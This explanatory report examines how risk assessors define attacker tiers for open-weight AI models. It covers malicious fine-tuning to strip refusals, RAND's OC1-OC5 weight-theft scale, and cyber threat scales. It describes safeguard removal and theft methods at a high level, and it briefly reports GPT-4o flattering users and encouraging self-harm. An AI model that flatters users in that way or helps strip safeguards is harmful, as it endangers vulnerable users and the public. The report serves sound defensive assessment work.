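# Attacker tiers in risk assessments of open-weight AI models

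## What is an attacker tier, and what does an assessor use it for?

An attacker tier is a group of attackers who a risk assessor assumes have roughly the same skill, people, money, time and equipment. Assessors use tiers to estimate what harm a malicious person could do with an AI model before its developer publishes it for anyone to download. The harm depends a good deal on who the attacker is, since a government laboratory can do more with the same files than a student with a gaming computer can.

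### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary but large computer files. Those of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the trade outlet Forkast. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Many people call such models "open source", usually inaccurately, because most of the developers don't release their training data and training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, notes. Users of a closed model don't have the weights, so they send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.

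A developer can roll back a closed model when something goes wrong, but not an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites that host models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies already on private disks.

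Developers also lose the ability to see what people do with the model. The operator of a closed model can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that these controls don't bind a person who runs the weights directly, since that person decides which filters to leave on. Researchers are trying to hide fingerprints in weights to trace copies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge these fingerprints harder to sustain in open models than in closed ones and describe monitoring after release as underdeveloped. In practice, the developer has one chance to judge the risk, before publishing the weights.

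### Removing refusals and adding skill

Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further. Fine-tuning is this further training of an existing model on chosen data or tasks. Most of it is harmless, as when a hospital adapts a model to its medical notes or a university adapts one to a minority language. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same methods to remove a model's refusals or to make it better at causing harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) treats removing refusals and increasing harmful capability as separate operations. The distinction matters because they require very different things of the attacker.

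Removing refusals is cheap and gives the attacker access to the knowledge already in the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one research team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Developers have since looked for safeguards that survive further training, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many attackers don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because thousands of modified copies of released models have already been published with their safeguards disabled.

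Adding skill takes more work than removing refusals. The attacker has to gather material from the harmful field, turn it into training tasks, find a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and pay for a longer training run. This work draws on the attacker's domain knowledge, which is what they know about a field such as virology or hacking without the model's help. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their own biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. The effects of adding skill and removing refusals can also be hard to separate in test results. When a model scores higher on a biology test after malicious fine-tuning, some of the gain may be new skill and some may only be answers it used to withhold.

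### Tiers, actors, motives and profiles

An attacker tier is a way for an assessor to choose which attacker to consider. The assessor has to choose if removing refusals takes tens of dollars and adding skill takes a laboratory's worth of staff, because what an attacker could do then depends on the attacker's money and staff.

An attacker tier groups actors by their means. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, is one actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, estimates that its sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars. Its tier would include any group with similar means, even one nobody has heard of. Assessors need tiers before a release because no one has misused the model yet, so there are no culprits to study.

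An attacker's motive doesn't determine their tier either. "Terrorist" describes what somebody wants, and the word covers both Aum Shinrikyo and the person who stabbed the British member of parliament Stephen Timms in 2010. Zhang estimates that the person who stabbed Timms spent at most $75. An assessor would learn almost nothing about one of these attackers from a test designed with the other in mind.

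The threat-actor profile is closer to a tier. It describes one hypothetical attacker by several separate attributes, and Zhang proposes six, leaving out identity and affiliation. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with months to spare, little money and only everyday experience of chatbots. Because a profile lists attributes separately, an assessor can see that this attacker is strong in biology but weak in computing. A tier hides that unevenness but gives the assessor a label short enough to put into a rule.

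Attacker tiers are usually labelled hobbyist, organised group and state programme. This report uses these labels for convenience, but each covers a wide range of attackers. A hobbyist may be a teenager or a machine-learning engineer with a free weekend. An organised group may be five criminals who rent servers or a hierarchy of a hundred people with its own research staff. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to "moderately-resourced" state programmes, which makes sense only if such programmes differ considerably in their resources. Unless the labels are defined by skills, budgets and timeframes, two readers can agree on a label and have different people in mind.

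### One model, three attackers

Suppose that an assessor wants to know whether a new open-weight model would help someone break into computer networks.

If the attacker can only run the model, the assessor downloads it and gives it hacking tasks without changing the weights, perhaps using published methods for getting around refusals. Each refusal lowers the score. How much protection refusals provide varies by model. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a test of ten models on 1,290 stages of cyber work. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability. Among the three open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times and GLM 5.3 never. With models like these, even an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model would seldom meet a refusal.

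An attacker in the next tier can fine-tune the model on one machine. To assess this tier, the assessor first uses free tools and a modest dataset to train away the model's refusals, then sets the tasks. The resulting score mostly reflects what the model could already do. For a model that refuses half of all hacking requests, the scores before and after this training will differ widely, but for GLM 5.3 they might be nearly the same, based on the evidence in *CyberDualEval*.

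The assessor uses a third procedure for a team with its own training system. The assessor collects hacking exercises, has the model practise on them with access to a computer terminal, rewards it when it succeeds, and then tests the trained model. Wallace and colleagues considered this sort of attacker, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The trained model may score higher than the model could have scored when it was released.

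The same weights can therefore get three scores, each correct for a different attacker. Model size also affects who can fine-tune the weights. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At their published size, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill eighteen H100s before any training began, and a typical server holds eight. Compression reduces the number of chips needed, but "can fine-tune on one machine" still describes fewer people for a model of this size than for a small one. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest open-weight models, the risk from fine-tuning lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

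Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do, and the attacker tier determines its details as well as its broad method. For example, a tester may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred. As Zhang observes, the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker can spend on failures, and most safety policies leave it open. The length of each attempt also matters. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which success on cyber tasks rose with the amount of text the model could process and produce. A tester who limits that amount to save money will underestimate what a rich attacker could do, but may be about right for a poor one.

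Assessors also need the tier to measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave novices biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading models answered about four times as accurately as those who had only internet search. A trained virologist would start from a much higher baseline, so the trial result does not apply to her. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, also depends on the tier. Someone who can fine-tune last year's open-weight model has a different starting point from someone who can only run it, so the new model adds a different amount for each of them.

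### Why two results need the same attacker

Published safety policies seldom describe the attacker precisely. Zhang reviewed the policies of the twelve leading developers that had issued one by 21 April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker in connection with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most exact comes from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Its hacker has the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Amazon and Anthropic give a level of education. Other descriptions use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without specifying how much skill or what resources, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published this kind of information,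 although they are the ones who cannot withdraw a model after release.

Developers can test against a precisely defined attacker even if their policy describes attackers vaguely. OpenAI's policy refers to novices, terrorists and professional hackers, but Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave their attacker a specific budget and list of equipment. An outsider who has only the policy cannot tell how precise the test was. Suppose two developers each announce that their model gives "moderately resourced" attackers little help, but one gave its testers a weekend and $500 while the other gave them three months and $1 million. The first announcement is much weaker than the second, although the wording is the same. Zhang concludes that a result without a stated attacker cannot be interpreted reliably, and that two such results cannot be compared at all. The first conclusion may be a little strong,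 because a model's failure under lavish testing is informative whichever attacker the testers had in mind, but the second seems right.

Studies of safeguards can assume very different attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence in which the developer locks a small, safety-critical part of the weights, and its experiments assume an attacker with far fewer resources than the original developer had. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences wear away, and its attacker controls the data, the training method and the number of training steps, with no stated limit on money or skill. A defence could hold in the first setting and fail in the second without the two findings contradicting each other. A developer deciding whether to rely on it would still have to ask which attacker is more likely.

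*Gradient Immunity* leaves out stronger attackers on the grounds that, with much greater resources, they could train or adapt a separate harmful model, so protecting this one would matter less. That is reasonable for the strongest attackers, but it overlooks those in between, who could never build a comparable model from scratch but can afford a great deal of further training on a released one. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind. The released weights matter most for these attackers because they could not have produced such weights themselves.

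No one seems to have measured how much damage vagueness does in practice in AI assessments. Zhang offers an analogy from finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social conduct. Their ratings correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what the agencies chose to assess account for 38% of the divergence. The analogy is only suggestive, because a hacking test has a right answer in a way that a rating of corporate conduct does not.

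Developers have good reasons to worry about different attackers, and Zhang argues that a common set of attacker tiers would not force them all to test against the same one. It would give them a shared vocabulary that makes their disagreements explicit. This works only if the vocabulary includes figures, because developers can already use a term like "well-resourced" and mean different things by it. In 2024, the American research organisation RAND described five levels of operational capacity by headcount, budget and time, but it designed them for people who steal weights, not people who download them.

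## What do RAND's five operational-capacity levels measure, and what carries over to fine-tuning?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies can protect unpublished models from theft, defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The levels are more exact than the attacker descriptions in most safety policies, so assessors of open-weight models have good reason to borrow them. But some of the capabilities they measure are useful only for stealing models.

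### The five levels

RAND describes a typical operation for each level, and the level includes any operation that is roughly as capable or less capable. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target organisation |
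| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information-security professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access to sensitive resources |
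| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

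RAND grades operations, so the same people can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who launches a crude attack on thousands of random targets is running an OC1 operation. A capable group's attack on a low-priority target is an OC2 operation. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they want most. Attacker tiers, by contrast, sort the attackers. A state weapons programme belongs in a high tier even when it runs a small operation, such as assigning one engineer to a downloaded model for a week.

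The budgets also leave out what the attacker already owns. A way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but as RAND points out, a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. Two operations with the same $10 million budget may therefore differ greatly in strength.

### How RAND built the scale

The study rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national governments' security services or similar bodies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND chose none of these groups for knowledge of biology or chemistry, which a study of theft did not need.

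RAND developed the five levels in consultation with experts and gives no calculation for the individual figures. It describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum rather than distinct kinds of attacker. Readers are supposed to choose the level closest to the attacker they're worried about and adjust for the differences.

Attackers vary in money, expertise, number of people, infrastructure and existing access to the target. RAND deliberately reduces all of these to one scale, although STIX, a format RAND cites for exchanging information about cyber threats, lists some of them separately. Each level includes, by definition, the capacities of all the levels below it. A company's security team can therefore work through the levels in order, because whatever stops OC3 should also stop OC1 and OC2. But this works only if an attacker's resources rise together. Somebody with a year to spare,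 $500 and no colleagues has the time of an OC4 operation and the budget of an OC1 operation, and the scale can't record both.

RAND treats each level's title as an intuitive example and says that the definition overrides it. Three criminals with $8,000 and a few weeks are closer to OC2 than to OC3, even if the police call them a cybercrime syndicate. When a safety policy mentions "OC3" in passing, a reader who knows only the title will picture a gang and may forget the budget, infrastructure and insider in the definition.

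### Scoring 38 ways to steal weights

After defining the levels, RAND estimated what an operation at each one could do. It compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories ranging from running unauthorised code to bribery and physical break-ins. It found evidence that most of the methods had been used in practice. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts said they had been used in cases that never became public.

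Each method has a score from 1 to 5 for each level. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. Here are six of the 38 rows:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that the target has failed to update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
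| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of flaws unknown to the software's makers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with basic, widely available security. If an attack method is meant to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the operation, given the costs and risks.

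Repeated attempts can make even a low-scoring method likely to succeed. If a method has a 20% chance of working, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of at least one success. RAND notes this effect, but when it decides which defences a company needs against a given level, it still treats a method as feasible for that level only if the score is above 1.

These numbers are judgements that RAND's researchers reached by asking the experts for estimates, showing them tentative scores, collecting objections and holding workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they disagreed with. Because some experts gave ranges or answered only in words, RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND overruled experts only where known attacks contradicted them.

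Each score reflects whichever member of the level is best at that method. This makes sense for a defender, who has to stop the best thief at a given level. But it means that a column of the table doesn't describe any single attacker, and someone with all the abilities in it would be stronger than any real member of the level. The problem is worst at OC3, which contains famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The score for gaining direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3. Employees with staff passes may well account for that rise, while the criminal groups may account for OC3's score of 4 for finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

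RAND put people as different as a disgruntled employee and a ten-person syndicate in the same level because robust protection against them requires a similar investment. The protective measures overlap only in part, so RAND's recommended defences for this level combine the measures needed against everyone in it. Once a developer has published the weights, it no longer spends anything on guarding them, so the reason for grouping these attackers no longer applies.

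The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so an assessor who borrows the upper levels has less expert agreement to rely on. The experts' views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical intrusion, spying and attacks through suppliers, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. Secrecy adds to the disagreement because experts without access to classified or unpublished cases have little evidence. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that most of the operations they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public, and RAND warns that the public record will understate what states can do.

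### RAND's 2026 study

RAND returned to the levels two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which considers the theft of techniques and know-how, such as a better way of training a model. The paper reprints the definitions of OC1 to OC5 with every figure unchanged.

They changed the list of methods and the defences. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Their list has 44 methods, most of which come from the earlier study. Six are new, because an idea can leak in ways that a file of several terabytes can't, such as through a conversation or a glance at somebody's screen. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and obtaining leaks through former employees.

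The 2026 study doesn't adapt the levels to people who modify published models, but it does touch on what they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The five levels grade only how well an attacker can obtain the recipe, whereas for an open-weight model the only question is how well the attacker can use what is already public.

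### What still counts once the weights are free

RAND leaves published models out of its study, reasoning that there is no value in securing particular copies once anyone can download a model. It deals only briefly with what happens after a theft, noting that the thief needs computing power to run the model, which was already cheap in 2024, and must know the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise write that a thief can run and fine-tune stolen weights without investing in more research. That is fair for running a model or removing its refusals, but it understates the work of adding skills, since Wallace and colleagues had to build datasets and training tasks before they could try to make their model more dangerous.

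So RAND's scale stops roughly where the open-weight attacker starts, and each element of it needs checking separately.

Having more people also helps with fine-tuning, because they can gather material, write training tasks and mark answers. But the people RAND counts have skills suited to theft. Everyone at OC2 and in the OC3 syndicate works in information security, and OC4 adds specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. A hundred such people would be very good at getting into a data centre but might not know how to teach a model virology.

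The exception is when the attacker wants the model for hacking. Skill in information security is then domain knowledge, which the attacker can use to choose exercises and judge whether the model's attacks work. RAND's levels therefore carry over better to hacking than to biological or chemical weapons, where security skill is of little use.

Time may matter even more after a model's weights are published than it does in a theft. A thief needs time to find a way in and risks discovery once inside. Someone who has downloaded the weights can work on them undetected for as long as they like, because the developer can't take the file back. However, RAND's scale includes a year of work only at OC4, together with 100 people and state support. A patient individual with a downloaded model can spend a year on it without the staff or the state support.

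Budget still matters in fine-tuning because the attacker has to pay for computing. OC1's limit of $1,000 is five times the $200 that one team needed to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. That budget alone would put the attacker at OC4, although fine-tuning on that scale needs neither 100 people nor an intelligence agency's infrastructure. An attacker's total spending can also be misleading if the money went to other things. Zhang estimates that Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost several times the OC4 limit, but an assessor can't infer from that whether the sect could have broken into a computer network or trained a model.

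A fixed budget also buys more as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, $1,000 of computing in 2026 would achieve as much as $8,000 did in 2024, which is most of the way from OC1's limit to OC2's. The rate may not hold for fine-tuning, but a dollar limit set in 2024 probably describes a more capable attacker now.

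**Infrastructure.** The servers and hacking tools RAND has in mind don't help an attacker download a public file. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is a supply of chips and a working training system. RAND's idea still applies, because a group that owns its chips can do far more with a small budget than a group that has to rent them. Hacking infrastructure becomes useful again if the attacker later uses the modified model against a victim's network.

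Once a model's weights are public, network access, break-ins, recruited insiders and intercepted communications lose nearly all their value to an attacker. Legal cover keeps some value, because a state programme doesn't have to hide its laboratory from its own police. The insider's position changes most. A disgruntled researcher is at OC3 because of their access to the company's weights, and after publication everyone has that access. The researcher may still be dangerous because they know how to train models, but RAND's definition doesn't count that skill.

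Without this element, the top levels of the scale differ less. By a count of RAND's table, nine of the 38 methods score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5 (the study's text gives eight). They include placing an agent in the company, getting past physical access controls, picking up stray signals from equipment, armed break-ins and military takeover. These methods distinguish a state from a criminal syndicate when the weights are protected, but they are of no use to someone who has already downloaded the weights. A state is still stronger than a syndicate because of its people, money and time, and other factors that RAND left out.

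Four of those omissions matter particularly for malicious fine-tuning:

- **Machine-learning skill.** Somebody has to choose the training method, set it up and notice when the training is damaging the model. RAND's list of professions doesn't mention this work. The amount of skill needed may be falling, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap and fairly simple techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, increase what public models can do.
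- **Training data.** A government laboratory may have years of unpublished results to train a model on, while a hobbyist depends on what is public.
- **Domain knowledge.** Zhang lists this among the things that RAND considers, which is true only in the sense that RAND's attackers know about information security and, at the top, about spying and physical operations.
- **Laboratories.** A biological or chemical weapon has to exist outside the computer. RAND's "physical operations" are part of stealing weights, and the scale has no entry for equipment, materials or people who can work with them.

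### An expert at the bottom of the scale

A virologist acting alone, with $800, six months of evenings and no experience in information security, would most closely fit OC1 on RAND's scale. She has less security skill than OC1 describes, but each level includes anyone less capable. Her six months would suit OC3, but an OC1 rating doesn't record that extra time.

OC1 is a reasonable description of her if the weights are on a company's servers. The highest score for any method at OC1 is 3, given to tricking staff, attacking unpatched software and using exposed passwords. Those scores are for the most capable OC1 attackers against a company with basic security, and each success is only a step towards the weights. She would very probably fail against a company with stronger security.

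Once the company publishes the weights, she can download them or a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. She can ask questions about her own field, recognise wrong answers and press for better ones. If the model is small enough to train on a rented machine, she can also train it on research papers she chooses. She can't afford the largest models or build a training system like the one Wallace and colleagues used, which limits what she could add to the model.

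With $1 million, the ten security professionals of an OC3 syndicate could pay for much more training, but none of them can tell a sound laboratory procedure from a plausible mistake. For a biological attack, the virologist may be better placed to use the model, even though she is two levels below them. The syndicate could hire a virologist and would then be stronger than she is, but the improvement would come from domain knowledge, which doesn't raise a group's level on RAND's scale.

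The model might still help a novice more than it helps the virologist, even if the novice ends up less dangerous than she is.

### Why publication removes Google DeepMind's reassurance

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to argue that attackers with modest resources pose little threat of theft. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security goals for models that reach them. It takes these goals from RAND, which defines five security levels to match the five operational capacities. Security level 3, for example, should stop most OC3 operations. The framework doesn't adopt RAND's lists of specific defences.

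Google DeepMind, in a passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Zhang quotes, expects the actors who would benefit most from a model's help to have low to medium resources. It judges them "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of RAND OC3 groups", where exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company. On this view, the actors who would gain most from the model mostly could not steal it, so the company can settle for security below the level designed to stop OC3.

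That argument has weaknesses even for a closed model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, objects to the company's plan in an earlier version of the framework to use only security level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He writes that this would stop opportunistic professionals but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders. His objection is stronger because OC3 includes insiders as well as syndicates. A disgruntled employee with very little money may still pose an OC3 threat because of their access. A syndicate might also steal the weights and then sell or leak them to people who could never have stolen them. RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

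Google DeepMind has since moved some way towards this position with version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, the new version raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Both kinds of attacker belong to OC3.

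This reassurance doesn't apply to open-weight models. A person with modest resources would have to steal unpublished weights or wait for someone else to leak them, but can simply download published ones. Google DeepMind may still be right that these actors gain the most and would be poor at stealing weights, but their difficulty stealing them no longer protects anybody. Before a release, an assessor therefore has most reason to study the people whom the company could largely discount when choosing its security measures.

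Google acknowledges part of this in version 3.0, where it warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards and give malicious actors access to critical capabilities. Both versions still let Google accept less security than the recommended level if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. To make that judgement, Google would need to know what actors with low to medium resources can do with weights they already have. An OC level doesn't provide that information, because a group's ability to break into Google is very weak evidence of its ability to retrain a model or grow a virus.

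## What do cyber threat-actor profiles contribute?

RAND's levels are one of several scales that security specialists have made for grading attackers. Some of the others focus on skill, and one grades the attack regardless of who carries it out. A scale may separate its levels by what the attacker can do, what the attacker has, or what the attack costs. The difference matters for open-weight models because publishing the weights makes some attacks much cheaper without making any attacker more skilled.

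### Separating skill from resources

Organisations that suffer cyberattacks often share what they learn about the attackers. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for sharing this information, so that one organisation's software can read another's records. OASIS (2021), the standards body responsible for STIX, based it on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and its members approved version 2.1 in June 2021.

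An analyst can use a STIX record to describe an attacker's type, role and sophistication. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, lists thirteen types, including activist, competitor, criminal, nation-state, spy and terrorist. The list mixes several kinds of information. "Activist" describes a motive, "nation-state" describes an employer, and "crime-syndicate" differs from "criminal" mainly in size. Most types reveal little about skill. A "hacker", for example, may have advanced skills or only run simple scripts from the internet.

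The seven roles describe who does what in an attack. One person may write the malicious software, another may run the servers, and a sponsor may pay them both. Attacker tiers usually assume that a single person or group does everything, which may be wrong for open-weight models. Someone who fine-tunes a model can give it to someone else, and the two may have very different skills.

STIX's sophistication levels are its closest equivalent to tiers. They run from "none", for people with average computer skills who run tools they don't understand, to "strategic", for states that plant flaws in commercial products. OASIS keeps skill separate from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources and an unskilled one may have those of a crime ring. RAND's single scale can't properly describe either kind of attacker.

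At the top of the scale, though, the OASIS levels also depend on resources. OASIS describes "innovators", the second-highest level, as typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and it reserves the highest level, "strategic", for states. A lone researcher who invents new kinds of attack has an innovator's skill but not the money or colleagues, so an analyst would have to decide which part of the definition to ignore.

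The STIX sophistication levels also cover only skill with computers, so the virologist at the bottom of RAND's scale would rank near the bottom of this one too, whatever she knows about viruses.

### Using, finding and creating flaws

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) reports an 18-month study by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. It sorts attackers into six tiers. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new flaws, and those in Tiers V and VI can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in systems that had none.

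Creating a flaw is the least familiar of these, and the task force illustrates it with a Soviet operation. Soviet agents replaced a bar inside IBM electric typewriters with a device that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen of these typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. American officials discovered the devices only after a tip from another country's intelligence service.

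Five of the six tiers match levels in STIX:

| What the attacker can do | STIX level | Defense Science Board tier |
|---|---|---|
| Run tools without understanding them, but not attack a chosen target | None | No equivalent |
| Use other people's tools against known flaws | Minimal | I |
| Use attack toolkits proficiently and make small changes to them | Intermediate | No equivalent |
| Build their own tools for publicly known flaws | Advanced | II |
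| Find and use flaws or malicious code that nobody else knows about | Expert | III |
| Do the same in organised, well-funded professional teams | Innovator | IV |
| Create flaws in products during design, manufacture or supply | Strategic | V |
| Combine hacking with all of a state's military and intelligence capabilities | No equivalent | VI |

The matching descriptions share so much wording that OASIS probably took them from the task force, or both took them from the same source. The agreement between the two scales is therefore weak evidence that the boundaries are in the right places.

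The task force separates its pairs of tiers by what attackers can do, and separates the tiers within each of the upper two pairs by attackers' resources. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in having larger, better-organised teams, and Tier VI differs from Tier V in having the money, people and equipment to run many operations at once. The task force also gives a dollar figure for the investment each tier requires. It admits that one boundary can be unclear, because a state may use a criminal group as a proxy and give it access to better capabilities than the group's own.

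Low-tier attackers can still do a lot of damage. The US military tests its defences with red teams, groups of its own people who play the attacker. According to the Defense Science Board, small red teams with little time and tools from the internet disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyberattack. Most of what those teams did would fall within Tiers I and II.

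The task force made the tiers to help the Department of Defense choose its defences. It argued that good ordinary defences can stop Tiers I and II, that Tiers III and IV also require plans for limiting damage, and that Tiers V and VI require deterrence as well. The developer of an open-weight model can match its defences to the tiers only before release.

### Adding up what an attack costs

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators who use it estimate an attack's "attack potential", roughly the effort it requires. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the standard's evaluation method to one family of systems, lists five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment the attack requires. The evaluator gives points for each factor and adds them up.

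Slides from an industry working group, GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), give these ranges for the general method:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (less than a week) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (a layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

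Equipment earns further points. The levels therefore depend on what an attack requires, including skill and secrecy as well as money, so an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether the attacker is a spy or a student. One resource can also make up for another, so evaluators can score both a slow attack by an amateur and a fast attack by specialists.

Evaluators can use the score to decide when to stop testing. They assume that attackers have a certain attack potential, and according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators aren't expected to test possible flaws that would take more than this to exploit. Assessors of open-weight models could use a similar rule. Without one, they can always try a longer training run or a better dataset, and they have no standard for how much effort is enough.

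In the version for smartcards, the evaluator scores two phases separately and then adds the points. The phases are identification, which means working out how to carry out the attack, and exploitation, which means carrying it out. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) calls this distinction essential, partly because someone may publish a script for the attack on the internet.

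The same distinction exists in malicious fine-tuning. Someone has to find a working training method and collect the data, which may take months. If that person publishes the modified model, everyone else can skip the first phase and download the result. Adding up the effort of both phases would be accurate for the first attacker but would greatly overstate the effort for later ones.

### What happens to the points when the weights are public

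None of the Common Criteria documents above covers published model weights, so applying the method to such weights takes some inference. Suppose an evaluator scores an attack in which someone obtains a model and trains it to ignore its safeguards. If the weights are on the developer's servers, the attacker may need secret knowledge of the company's systems and may have only a brief chance to get in. These two factors can contribute up to 21 of the 48 points available before equipment is counted.

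When the developer publishes the weights, the scores for knowledge of the target and window of opportunity fall to zero or close to it, because anyone can inspect the file and nobody can revoke access. Some knowledge may stay private, such as the training data or the details of a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning, and needing it might still add a few points. The rest of the score has to come from time, expertise and equipment.

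The method's weighting of time then looks odd. An attack that takes a layman more than six months scores 19 points for time and none for expertise, while one that takes several experts less than a week scores 1 for time and 8 for expertise. On these two factors, the layman's attack counts as more than twice as demanding, although many people have six months of free evenings and very few can assemble a team of experts.

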